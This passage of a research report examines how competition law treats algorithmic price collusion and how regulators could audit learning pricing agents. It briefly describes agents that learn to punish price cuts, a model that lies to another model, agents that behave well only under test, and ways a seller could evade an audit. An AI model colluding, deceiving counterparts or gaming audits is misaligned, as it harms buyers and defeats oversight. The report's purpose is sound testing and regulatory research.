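Whether a high price breaks competition law depends mostly on how sellers came to charge it, not on how high it is. In the earlier two-seller example, both sellers earn more if they charge 9 instead of 7. They might reach 9 because their managers agreed on it, because both follow the advice of one pricing tool, or because each seller's own agent learned to charge it. Buyers lose 180 in every case. In the United States and Europe, the agreement between managers is illegal, following a shared tool's advice often is, and charging a price that separate agents learned mostly isn't.

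Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Courts require some form of agreement and apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements between companies and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without agreeing on terms. Britain's Competition Act 1998 has nearly the same rule.

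### People agree and software carries it out

*AI and collusion* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a 2016 case in which two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep the agreement. American prosecutors had charged an executive over a similar scheme a year earlier, according to a comparison of state pricing laws on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' articles.

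The software makes no legal difference in such cases. American courts presume that price-fixing between competitors is unreasonable, so nobody has to prove that prices rose. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as ten years in prison and a $1 million fine for a person, and a fine of $100 million for a company.

The same reasoning should apply to learning agents. If two sellers agreed to train their agents to maximise the sellers' joint profit, the agreement would be the offence, whatever the agents later learned.

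### Rivals share one pricing tool

When sellers share a pricing tool, an American court is unlikely to find price-fixing unless the sellers agreed among themselves. Lawyers describe the arrangement as a wheel, in which the supplier is the hub, its contracts with the sellers are the spokes, and an agreement among the sellers would be the rim.

Two federal appeals courts have ruled in cases about hotel software from Cendyn. The Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025) concerned hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. Guests alleged that room prices rose after the hotels adopted the software, and that Cendyn advertised a 90% acceptance rate for its recommendations. On appeal they dropped the claim that the hotels had agreed with each other, and argued only that the hotels' separate software licences had together pushed prices up. They didn't allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential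 data to advise another.

The guests lost. The judges reasoned that a hotel that buys pricing advice still wants to win guests from its rivals, just as it would if all the hotels had hired the same market research firm. They added that their analysis might have been different if Cendyn had shared confidential data. The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, urged the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case in *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* (2025). The Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2026.

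In July 2026 the Third Circuit let a similar case about Atlantic City casino hotels go ahead in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). These guests did allege pooling. They said each hotel supplied its current private prices and occupancy, knew that its rivals did the same, and received recommendations based on everyone's data. Similar prices alone don't show an agreement, so plaintiffs without direct evidence also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire or conduct against a company's own interest. The guests alleged that the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. The judges gave this weight because casino hotels have an extra reason to fill their rooms, since their guests also gamble.

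The hotels had adopted the software at various times over 14 years, and argued that this was too spread out to be a conspiracy. The judges answered in their ruling that AI tools adapt to new data, so collusion may begin long after a company installs them.

The guests still have to prove their allegations. But the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging among American courts that a claim about shared pricing software can survive an early motion to dismiss only if it alleges that the supplier pooled competitors' private data.

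European law makes a similar distinction. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the EU's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors allow a company to feed public data to its pricing software, but competitors who pool sensitive data in one supplier's tool may be colluding. Simmons & Simmons' *What's in the new Horizontal BERs and Guidelines?* adds that entering such data into a shared tool can itself count as disclosing it to a competitor.

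Companies can also become liable by going along with a tool's rules. In *Eturas*, a 2016 Lithuanian case, a booking platform capped travel agents' discounts at 3%. The EU's highest court ruled that agents who knew of the cap and accepted it could be liable without any formal agreement among them, according to Mondaq's *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing*.

### What RealPage may still learn from

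The rent software company RealPage has faced the most prominent cases about shared pricing tools. Under the settlement the US Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents. The company may train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old, and may not use models that determine geographic effects for areas smaller than a state. It must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. A judge has since approved the settlement, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

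These terms regulate what a pricing model learns as well as what it does. Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* explains that the 12-month limit reflects the usual length of a lease. The settlement still lets RealPage use public rents. Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, quoted by Common Dreams, called the settlement a sham, arguing that sellers can fix prices with public data too. The simulations described earlier partly support his objection, since many of the simulated sellers learned to keep prices high by watching each other's public prices.

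Renters have separately won $359.9 million from 41 landlords and management companies, in settlements that a federal court approved on 15 October 2026. The order dismisses only the claims against companies that settled, although Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, describes the case as settled. The renters' claims against RealPage continue, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. Morrison Foerster reports that a group of states is still suing RealPage and three landlords.

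The companies that settled with the renters deny wrongdoing, and the court never ruled on the allegations, so the settlements don't establish whether the software broke the law. They may not deter much either. The fund covers seven years of rent, but equals only about a quarter of the harm to tenants that Calder-Wang and Kim estimated for one year. (Their estimate includes landlords outside the case.)

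### New state laws

Three American states have passed laws aimed at pricing software.

| | California | New York | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 15 December 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Markets | All | Rental housing | Rental housing |
| Competitors' data | Public or private | Public or private | Private only |
| Main ban | Using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an anticompetitive agreement, or while coercing someone to follow its recommendations | Knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that coordinates between landlords | Using such software to set rents or occupancy levels |

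California's law, Assembly Bill 325, is the broadest. The Division of Petroleum Market Oversight's *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter from a state regulator to petrol companies, quotes the main provisions. A "common pricing algorithm" is any method, used by two or more persons, that draws on competitors' data to influence prices or other terms of sale, even if it only recommends them.

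Two rival shops might well meet this definition if each asks the same language model to set its prices and shows it the other's public prices. But they would break the law only if they had also made an anticompetitive agreement or someone had coerced a seller. The law doesn't define coercion. According to the comparison on Mondaq, lawmakers' notes suggest that it could include a financial penalty or hiding a seller's listings, so a marketplace that demoted sellers for ignoring its recommended price could be at risk.

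An earlier draft published by the California Legislature would have gone much further, banning any pricing algorithm that uses competitors' private data or was trained on it, even without proof of an agreement. The final law does not cover companies' own tools. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* quotes the official analysis of the bill, which says that businesses with proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected". A company that trains its own agent to shape a rival's learning therefore seems to be outside the law.

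The law also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs need only describe facts that make an agreement plausible and don't have to rule out independent action. A&O Shearman's *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) says that most California courts already applied this standard. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to Alston & Bird (2025).

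New York's law may not survive in its present form. A company that makes rent-setting software has sued the state, arguing that price recommendations are constitutionally protected speech.

Laws on personalised prices address a different problem, in which one seller charges different customers different amounts. This can happen even if the seller has no competitors. New York also requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. If two sellers both charge every customer the same price, neither has anything to disclose under that law.

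### Separate agents learn high prices on their own

The Third Circuit borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission. If it would be illegal for a man named Bob to collect every company's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, it is probably illegal for an algorithm to do the same. The test doesn't help when each company has its own agent, because no single intermediary collects all the plans and advises every company.

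The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study, for example, learned to punish price cuts without exchanging messages. Their owners would have made no agreement and shared no private data. American law allows companies to watch and respond to each other's prices, even if each expects the others to do the same. Morrison Foerster reports that in September 2026 a Justice Department official advised companies to know what data goes into their pricing tools and where the results go. An owner of one of these sellers could follow that advice and find nothing wrong.

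EU law reaches much the same result. Companies may adapt "intelligently" to what their competitors do, but may not have direct or indirect contact that is likely to influence a competitor's strategy, according to Mondaq's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange*. Raising a price to influence what another agent learns could arguably count as such contact, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the freedom to adapt, because every public price informs competitors.

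Some legal powers don't require regulators to show that companies reached an agreement or understanding. The most useful is probably the British market investigation, which lets the CMA examine a whole market and remedy problems caused by coordination. A Mondaq review of British and European enforcement notes that remedies can include forcing a company to sell part of its business. Greenberg Traurig's *AI and Consumer Markets* reports that British regulators are considering whether this and other powers could apply to AI agents. The regulators' joint DRCF paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, warns that agents may learn to coordinate whether or not anyone intended it.

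The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge "unfair methods of competition", sometimes even when companies have made no agreement. A federal appeals court limited this power in 1984, when it rejected a case against makers of a petrol additive who had separately adopted practices that kept prices high. The judges wanted evidence that the companies had an anticompetitive purpose or lacked a legitimate business reason. The FTC might have such evidence against a company that deliberately shaped a rival's agent to raise prices, especially if the company's training objective rewarded the rival's high prices. It would be much harder to challenge companies whose agents were naive learners, although buyers might pay just as much.

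The EU's ban on abusing a dominant position can also apply to several companies that act as one. According to The Culled Criterion's *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), guidelines from September 2026 let shared pricing algorithms count as evidence of such joint dominance. The site is written with AI assistance, so it is a weak source. The guidelines concern abuses that shut out competitors, not high prices.

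### Rules about learning itself

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", which the Act calls feedback loops. For instance, a hiring system might reject most applicants from one district and later learn from a staff list that includes hardly anyone from there.

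The duty applies only to "high-risk" systems, and it falls on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance for individuals. Setting prices for petrol, hotel rooms or flights isn't on the list, so the duty doesn't cover most pricing agents.

The duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under the proposed dates, the duty would not yet bind anyone.

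Even for high-risk systems, Article 15(4) fits shaping poorly because it concerns a system's own biased output feeding back into it, whereas in shaping, one agent's behaviour changes what another learns. Article 15(5) is closer because it requires protection against attacks such as tampering with training data, but a competitor that merely sets its own prices is not obviously carrying out an attack.

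Financial trading has stricter rules. EU trading firms must test an algorithm before they first use it or substantially update it. They must also have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once. American brokers must have automatic checks that block orders above set limits. Testing before each update works better for software that people revise occasionally than for an agent that changes after every session. Regulators also designed these rules mainly to prevent sudden disorder. Speculators that had learned to buy slowly and share the profit, as in the market model described earlier, would cause no such disorder and might pass every test.

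### When one company's agent exploits another's

A company can't usually avoid liability by blaming its software. The enforcement review on Mondaq finds that authorities have consistently held businesses responsible for their automated systems, even when they claimed not to know how the algorithms worked. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) describes British guidance from March 2026 under which consumer law applies to AI agents just as it does to people. A business is accountable even for an agent that someone else supplied, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

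It is less clear that exploiting another company's agent breaks any law. Consumer law could help people manipulated by a system like Dezfouli and colleagues', but usually not a business whose purchasing agent had learned to accept bad terms. Fraud generally requires a false or misleading representation. One model made such a representation when it told GPT-OSS-120B that scissors beat rock, and a company whose agent made a similar false claim in a real negotiation could be liable. ShapeLLM's agent exploited its co-player only through its choice of moves, without making any claims.

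Financial markets offer the nearest precedents. In 2017 an American appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Coscia, a trader whose program placed large orders that it was designed to cancel. The orders moved the price and misled other traders about demand. Two Norwegian day traders worked out how an American broker's pricing program reacted to small trades and made money by moving its prices. A lower court convicted them of market manipulation, but Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2012.

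A shaping agent that sells at the prices it posts is more like the Norwegian traders, whose trades were real, than like Coscia, whose orders were a pretence. If other courts took a similar view, the exploited company would bear its loss unless it had a contract that covered the problem or could show its own software supplier was at fault.

American predatory pricing law may not stop an agent from driving a competitor out of business. The CMA cites research by Nikandrova and Parekh in which agents built on language models learned, without help, strategies for excluding competitors. Under that law, a low price normally counts as predatory only if it is below cost and the company is likely to recover its losses later. In the two-seller example, where each unit costs 4 to make, a shaping agent could undercut its rival at 7 until the rival gave up, and its price would still be well above cost.

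### Should independent learning stay lawful?

In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) argue that the law is wrong to focus on communication when dealing with learning agents. In their view, good learners can't avoid creating useful information about each other, even if they never exchange a message.

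Their proof starts from an example like this one, in which a learner chooses among three actions for 1,000 rounds. The actions give rewards of ½, −1 and 0 in each of the first 500 rounds, and −1, 1 and 0 in each of the last 500. Playing any single action throughout would earn at most 0 in total. A learner has no swap regret if it couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. Such a learner must play the first action for the first 500 rounds, which earns 250. After the rewards change, it can lose at most that 250 before it has to abandon the first action. It must then play the second action for at least 250 rounds, which earns at least 250.

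So the learner ends at least 250 ahead of any single action. It could do this only because its past results contained information about what the other side was doing. Hartline and colleagues prove that every learner with no swap regret does this in some games against a co-player that adjusts gradually, as many standard algorithms do.

They conclude that regulators can't ban all implicit exchange of information without also banning learners that find competitive prices. They would prefer regulators to examine outcomes and how the algorithms work, for example by running statistical tests on sellers' data and checking shared suppliers more closely.

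Existing law contains no ban as broad as the one Hartline and colleagues make a good argument against. They describe the California and New York laws as complete bans on algorithms, but California's does not cover companies' own tools, and New York's applies only to coordination between landlords. They also define "information" much more broadly than the law defines communication, including anything an agent learns from its own results. Their proof relies on specially constructed games, which they acknowledge may not be typical.

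The case for leaving independent conduct lawful is partly practical. The Ninth Circuit's judges pointed out that companies compete by setting profitable prices and that the law doesn't require them to ignore information just because their competitors have it too. An order to ignore rivals' prices might make prices less competitive, since Wu and Zeevi's simulated sellers reached competitive prices when they all took their rivals' prices into account.

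The law also cannot easily tell a manager not to notice that a price cut would start a price war. This is less of a problem with software, because a company can change its agent's learning rule or retrain it on different data. *Algorithmic Collusion*, an article on EU law, proposes requiring companies to design their algorithms to comply with competition law and to correct anticompetitive results that appear despite a compliant design.

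Whether sellers communicated seems a poor guide to whether learning agents harm buyers. But it would be unfair to punish a company for a high price that it neither planned nor could have recognised as collusive, and high prices can also come from rising costs or strong demand. Requiring the company to correct the problem once someone has identified it would be easier to justify. British market investigations already work somewhat like this, because the CMA can order changes without finding that anyone broke the law.

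## Testing learning agents for exploitation and collusion

A high price alone doesn't show whether a seller's agent is colluding, responding to higher costs or just pricing badly. Researchers have proposed several tests to tell these apart. Some can be run on a copy of the agent before release, and others need records from its use.

### Forcing a price cut

The best-known test comes from Calvano and colleagues, who used it to show that their Q-learning sellers punished price cuts. The tester stops both sellers from learning, makes one cut its price, and watches how the other responds.

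In Arslan and colleagues' version, two frozen sellers first play 40 rounds to let their prices settle. The researchers then make two copies of the market. They leave one alone and, in the other, force one seller to price four steps below its rival, on a scale with 20 steps between the competitive and monopoly prices. Over the next 25 rounds, they add up how far the rival's price falls below its price in the untouched copy. A rival that charges two steps less for three rounds scores 6.

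A positive score doesn't necessarily mean punishment, because a seller that cares only about the current round also lowers its price when a rival does. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the most profitable reply is about 1.66 to a price of 1.92 and about 1.57 to a price of 1.70. Even with no intent to punish, this seller would therefore lower its price by about 0.09 if its rival moved from 1.92 to 1.70.

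Arslan and colleagues calculate what such a seller would have done in both copies and subtract it from the score. When sellers kept the same visible rival and could not send messages, the score fell from 6.99 to 3.61. At starting points where the rival could see the cut, ordinary best replies accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment in three of the four conditions with visible prices, and for more than all of it in the fourth.

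The correction can also remove too much. A rival that punishes hard keeps the other seller's price low for longer, and the ordinary reply to a low price is also low, so the correction subtracts some real punishment. The sellers also saw prices only in broad ranges. At 43% of starting points, the cut left the price in the same range, so the rival could not detect it, and the correction pushed the score below zero. The test of whether a constant rival increases punishment had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect of interest, so its inconclusive result is weak evidence either way.

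Even a genuine drop in the rival's price may not deter price cuts. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites work by Epivent and Lambin in which price wars followed price rises as well as cuts, as Grondin and colleagues also found. It adds that strategies without a reward-and-punishment scheme can produce the same pattern. To rule this out, a tester would have to try every possible deviation, which researchers have done for markets with two prices but not for Calvano and colleagues' market with 15. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), the rival still punished the price cut in about 20% of the simulations where cutting was profitable, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

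The test fails when sellers can't see each other's prices, because a rival can't respond to a price cut it doesn't see. The score is then zero however high prices are. Arslan and colleagues found that a constant rival raised prices in these conditions. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls collusion "spurious" if the algorithms have failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable, and "genuine" if reward and punishment sustain it. To detect spurious collusion, a tester has to measure the profit that the seller passed up by not undercutting.

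### Measuring the profit a seller passed up

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed an audit that tests for collusion using the seller's own records. They assume that a seller isn't colluding if it charges close to the most profitable price, given what its rivals and customers are doing. They measure the distance from that price by swap regret, which they call calibrated regret.

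Let c be the seller's cost per unit, and x_t(q) the quantity it would have sold in round t at price q. For each price p that the seller charged, the auditor looks for the replacement q that would have earned the most in those same rounds. Over T rounds, the regret is

R(c) = (1/T) Σ_p max_q Σ_{t: p_t = p} [(q − c) x_t(q) − (p − c) x_t(p)].

Nobody observes what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge, so the auditor estimates this from the random choices of the seller's algorithm. In the earlier two-seller example, suppose the rival always charges 9, while the seller's algorithm picks 9 with probability 90% and 7 with probability 10%. The record of 100 rounds might look like this.

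| Price | Probability each round | Rounds at this price | Sales in each of those rounds | Profit in each of those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | 90 | 40 | 200 |
| 7 | 10% | 10 | 100 | 300 |

For each price, the auditor divides the sales in each round at that price by the probability of charging it, and counts zero for the other rounds. For a price of 7, this gives 10 × 100/0.1, or 10,000 units over 100 rounds, so the seller would have sold about 100 units a round by always charging 7. Replacing 9 with 7 would have gained it 100 in 90% of rounds, and the reverse would have gained nothing. Its regret is therefore 90 a round, whereas a seller that always charged 7 would have none.

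A simpler audit that compared the seller's profit only with the best single price would miss some collusion. Hartline and colleagues give an example with prices between 0 and 1, in which one seller can recognise customers who would pay no more than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price would have earned it more. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 instead of 0.66, and this shows up in its swap regret.

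For every round, the auditor needs the price, the quantity sold and the probability with which the algorithm chose each price, but not the algorithm's code or the rivals' prices. The 2024 audit works only if every price has some chance of being chosen in every round. A seller whose algorithm doesn't randomise this way can add random prices in a small share of rounds, which slightly reduces its profit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* doesn't require this randomisation. If a seller never tries a price, the auditor assumes it would have sold the same quantity as at the next lower price it did try, since customers shouldn't buy more when the price goes up. This gives the highest regret consistent with the data, so a seller can't pass the audit by avoiding certain prices.

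The amount of data the audit needs is a more serious obstacle. In the two-price example, Hartline and colleagues' formula guarantees that the auditor can tell a regret of 45 or less from one of 90 or more, with 95% confidence, after about 2 million rounds. At one price change every ten minutes, that would take 37 years. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but the audit is still better suited to markets with very frequent sales.

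The auditor also rarely knows the seller's costs, so it uses whichever plausible cost gives the lowest regret. If the seller in the example had a unit cost of 5.67 instead of 4, prices of 7 and 9 would be equally profitable and its regret would be zero, so it would pass if the auditor considered that cost plausible. A higher assumed cost also lowered a seller's estimated regret in simulations in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, where two Q-learners settled on prices of about 0.60 and 0.65, compared with competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. An auditor with a threshold of 0.006 would have passed that seller unless other evidence ruled out the higher cost.

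An honest but poor learner can score worse than a colluding one. Suppose the rival charges 7, and the seller still charges 9 in 90% of rounds because it has never worked out what its customers will pay. It sells nothing in those rounds, although it could have earned 150 in each by charging 7. Its regret averages 135 a round, compared with 90 for the colluding seller, even though its customers can buy from the rival. Hartline acknowledges that an ignorant seller looks the same as one that deliberately leads prices upwards. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* accepts such failures, arguing that good algorithms are easy to obtain and no profit-seeking company has a good reason to use a bad one. This is a fair argument for requiring better software, but a high regret score shouldn't count as proof of collusion.

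An auditor who examines sellers one at a time can also miss coordination between agents built on the same model. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed this for bidders in auctions.

### Mapping every response

If regulators can query the agents directly, they don't have to wait for years of sales data. Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose recording what two frozen sellers would charge after every possible pair of last-round prices. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 pairs. The auditor draws each pair as a point, with an arrow to the pair the sellers would charge next, to make a strategy graph. From any point, the arrows eventually lead to a resting point or a repeating cycle.

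With three prices, the graph has nine points. If the sellers compete, all nine arrows may lead straight to the point where both charge the low price. If the sellers instead rest at the high price and punish any departure from it, seven of the other points lead to the point where both charge the low price, and that point leads back to the high price. Eight return routes then pass through the punishment point, counting the one that starts there, whereas in the competitive graph each point outside the resting point lies only on its own route. Two arrows enter the resting point, compared with nine in the competitive graph.

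Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested these measures on 1,800 pairs of Q-learners, each trained for a million rounds. They varied how much the learners valued future profits, so that some pairs colluded and others mostly competed. They then compared each measure with the sellers' gain over competitive profit. The correlation was 0.67 for the number of routes through the busiest point, −0.67 for the number of arrows entering the resting point, and 0.57 for the average length of the return routes.

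A correlation of 0.67 means that the measure accounts for about 45% of the variation in profits. These figures are not accuracy rates. The study sets no score above which a pair counts as collusive, so it doesn't show how many of the 1,800 pairs an auditor would have classified correctly. It proposes the graph as a first screen that an authority could use to decide where to look more closely.

The auditor has to know what information each agent uses, get answers from every seller's agent, and check that these agents are the ones setting prices. The auditor doesn't need their code, training data, costs or sales. But the auditor can't tell from the shape of the graph whether the resting price is high, and the number of questions grows very quickly. Three sellers that each remember two rounds of 15 prices would need 11.4 million answers. A language model that also reads its own notes could face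 a practically endless number of situations.

These measures miss some collusion. If sellers respond to a price cut by competing forever, the high price sits in a small, separate part of the graph, and the main part looks competitive. Trained Q-learners rarely responded this way. The measures can also give false alarms. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired agents from different training runs, average profit fell from 65% to 14% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels, but many routes still passed through a single point. Among these new pairs, the concentration of routes had almost no relation to profit.

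### Certifying the learning rule

A strategy graph describes agents whose learning is frozen, so it can become outdated at their next update. A proof about the learning rule would also cover what the agents learn later. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, published in June 2026, gives such a proof for agents that learn to avoid dominated prices. In this proof, a price is dominated if some other price would have earned more in nearly every round so far.

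Calvano and colleagues' market shows why two such sellers end up competing. If neither charges more than the monopoly price of 1.92, the best reply to any price is at most 1.66, so a seller earns more by charging 1.66 than anything higher, whatever its rival charges. Both sellers therefore learn to drop prices above 1.66. The same reasoning then lowers their highest price to about 1.55, then to 1.51, and eventually to the competitive price of 1.47. The paper proves that in the long run, both sellers almost always charge a price within two steps of the competitive level on their price list.

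Many standard algorithms satisfy the condition, including exponential weights and every learner with vanishing swap regret. They still satisfy it if they keep a separate record for each price the rival might have charged last. Seeing the rival's last price is therefore not enough to make an agent collude. Q-learners differ from these algorithms in that they count future profits.

The result for this market assumes two sellers with equal costs and equally good products, a fixed list of prices, and a standard formula for demand. It also doesn't establish how long prices take to fall. Most importantly, it assumes that both sellers use such a rule. In the earlier example, one seller randomly charges $4 or $10, and its rival learns to charge $9. That price earns the rival more than any other in the 40% of rounds when the first seller charges $10, so it isn't dominated, and a certified learner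 could keep charging it.

If a company adopts such a rule, its agent can't accept a loss now for a larger gain later. This prevents the agent from starting a price war to discipline a rival, but also from offering a low introductory price to win repeat customers. Like a no-regret learner, it would also end up defecting in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The rule therefore suits an agent that sets shop prices better than one that manages a long relationship with a supplier.

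Someone would also have to check that the company uses the rule. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* describes a scheme in which the regulator writes a formal specification and sellers submit proofs that their algorithms meet it. Such a proof should be manageable for exponential weights, which takes only a few lines of code. It would be much harder for a language model because, as Hartline and colleagues point out, one can learn little about a neural network's behaviour from its code. The paper also describes a proposal by Chassang and Ortner to attach a monitoring program to any pricing algorithm, so that the two together have low regret.

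### Training an adversary

A company also needs to know whether other agents could exploit its own. The most direct test is to train an adversary against the company's agent. The tester rewards a new agent only for its own score, lets it play the company's agent many times, and records both agents' rewards throughout. The test has to run long enough for exploitation to appear, which took about 50 training steps when Piche and colleagues trained an adversary against GPT-OSS-120B.

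Their test used frozen models, which isn't enough for an agent that keeps learning. ShapeLLM's shaping agent slowly taught its co-player to accept almost nothing, which wouldn't have happened in a test that froze the co-player at the start. The tester also has to let the agent learn as it would in use, then restore its original weights and stored notes before each new attempt. A developer can do this thousands of times, but an outside tester would need a copy of the agent. An imitation may not be good enough, since Dezfouli and colleagues' system did much worse against a kind of learner it hadn't practised on.

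The tester should measure both agents' rewards because one score can be misleading. Press and Dyson's extorter earns 3.73 a round while its victim earns 1.91, which looks respectable on its own. When the agents are sellers, the tester should also record what buyers pay.

Testers should also pair the agent with learners it has never met. When Arslan and colleagues gave new rivals to sellers that had trained with one constant rival, profits fell by 18% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, which suggests that each seller had adapted to its particular rival. But in a later experiment with plain Q-learners, meeting strangers lowered profits by 18% of this gap for sellers that had trained with changing rivals and by 28% for sellers used to a constant rival, a difference that could have been due to chance. Without the group trained with changing rivals, a tester might have mistaken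 a general loss of profit from meeting strangers for adaptation to one rival.

A collusive agent can look harmless when tested with an unfamiliar partner. If a regulator tests every company's agent against the same standard test agent, it could miss collusion that breaks down with a new partner, as collusion did among Eschenbaum and Meylahn's re-paired sellers. To avoid this, the regulator would have to test competing companies' agents together or use records from the live market.

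### Why one pass is weak evidence

An agent that passes a test today may behave differently after its next update. Arslan and colleagues' sellers all started with prices that put their profits 39% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. After a million rounds with the same visible rival, their profits were 86% of the way there. Retraining can also change the result by chance, as it did in two of Piche and colleagues' eight runs. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so it could replace a version before a day-long test of it was finished.

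A regret audit has a similar limit, even though it uses records from the live market. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* describes a seller that flips a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. If the competitive one runs, the seller passes, because the audit covers only that run. The paper proves that no auditor can judge the algorithm itself from observed data alone.

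A company might also design its agent to behave well only during tests. Hartline and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a warning that software can hide bad behaviour from inspectors. Even without deception, a small number of clean results proves little. If an agent gives in to an adversary in 2% of sessions, it has a 36% chance of passing all 50 sessions in a test of 50 independent sessions.

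Repeated testing would require a saved copy of the agent for each test, including its stored notes, because two agents with identical weights can behave differently if their notes differ. The tester would also have to train new adversaries against each major version, since an old adversary has learned to exploit only the weaknesses of the version it was trained against. A regret audit would require the company to keep logging its prices, sales and price probabilities.

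Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If an honest seller has a 5% chance of failing each test, and the results are independent, weekly testing gives it a 93% chance of failing at least once in a year. A regulator could set a stricter standard of proof, but each test would then need more data, and the agent would have more time to change while the regulator collected it. Hartline and colleagues leave open whether an audit could instead run continuously, without a fixed end date.

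## Rules for marketplaces and for learning in deployment

An agent that keeps learning can change faster than anyone can test it. Instead of testing each version, a platform, company or regulator can control the market the agent learns in, or when and from whom it learns. Researchers have tried some of these controls in simulations, while others are only proposals.

### Changing who meets whom

A platform that decides which sellers compete with each other can vary the pairings so that the same two don't always meet. In experiments by Arslan and colleagues, sellers earned more when their rival stayed the same, but occasional changes of rival seem to be enough to prevent this. In a follow-up with plain Q-learners, giving each seller a 25% chance of a new rival after each episode (a change about every 200 rounds) lowered profits as much as re-pairing sellers after every episode.

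Some sellers don't respond to rematching. When rivals' prices were left out of the prompt, untrained Qwen language models earned more with a constant rival than with changing ones. The difference was 38% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. Models from two other families earned at least 84% of the gap whether their rival stayed the same or changed. Rematching also can't help where geography fixes the rival, as with two petrol stations on the same road, and sellers that see each other's prices may eventually learn to charge high prices even with rematching. Arslan and colleagues did not model the cost of rematching and don't claim that it is an effective remedy.

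The bigger objection is that lasting partnerships also help agents cooperate in ways that harm no one else. An agent that gives up reward to teach a co-player gets it back only if they meet again. Tewolde and colleagues measured cooperation among six language models in four social dilemmas, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The models averaged 0.59 with a lasting partner and 0.07 in one-off games. When partners changed every round but each model could see its new partner's record, the average was 0.32. Also showing the records of the partner's earlier partners lowered it to 0.23.

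Two other arrangements did better than lasting partnerships. Contracts, in which players agree to pay one another depending on what each does, produced an average of 0.80. A mediator, which plays on behalf of anyone who hands over the decision, produced an average of 0.70. Either could replace a lasting partnership between, for example, companies that share a fishery. But two sellers who used a contract to reward each other for high prices would have formed a cartel.

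A platform has good reason to rotate rival sellers, because customers pay more when rivals cooperate, but little reason to separate a buyer from a reliable supplier. The hard cases are companies that are both partners and rivals, such as two delivery firms that share a warehouse and compete for the same customers.

### Steering shoppers towards price cuts

Platforms also decide which products shoppers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give more exposure to sellers that cut their prices. The simple rule shows shoppers only the cheapest products. If sellers compete, this pushes prices down to cost, and buyers gain as long as they still see more than about 37% of the products. If sellers collude successfully, prices fall too little to make up for the lost choice, and buyers are worse off however many products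 the platform hides.

The dynamic rule also depends on past prices. The cheapest seller wins the display and keeps it in later rounds, unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. In the earlier two-seller example, a seller that cuts its price from 9 to 7 normally earns 300 only once, because its rival can match the cut. Under the dynamic rule with a margin of 3, the rival would have to charge less than 4, the cost of the product, to win the display back. The price cut therefore earns 300 in every round, and neither seller can count on the other to stay at 9. Johnson and colleagues prove that with a large enough margin, sellers can't sustain any price above cost, however much they value future profits.

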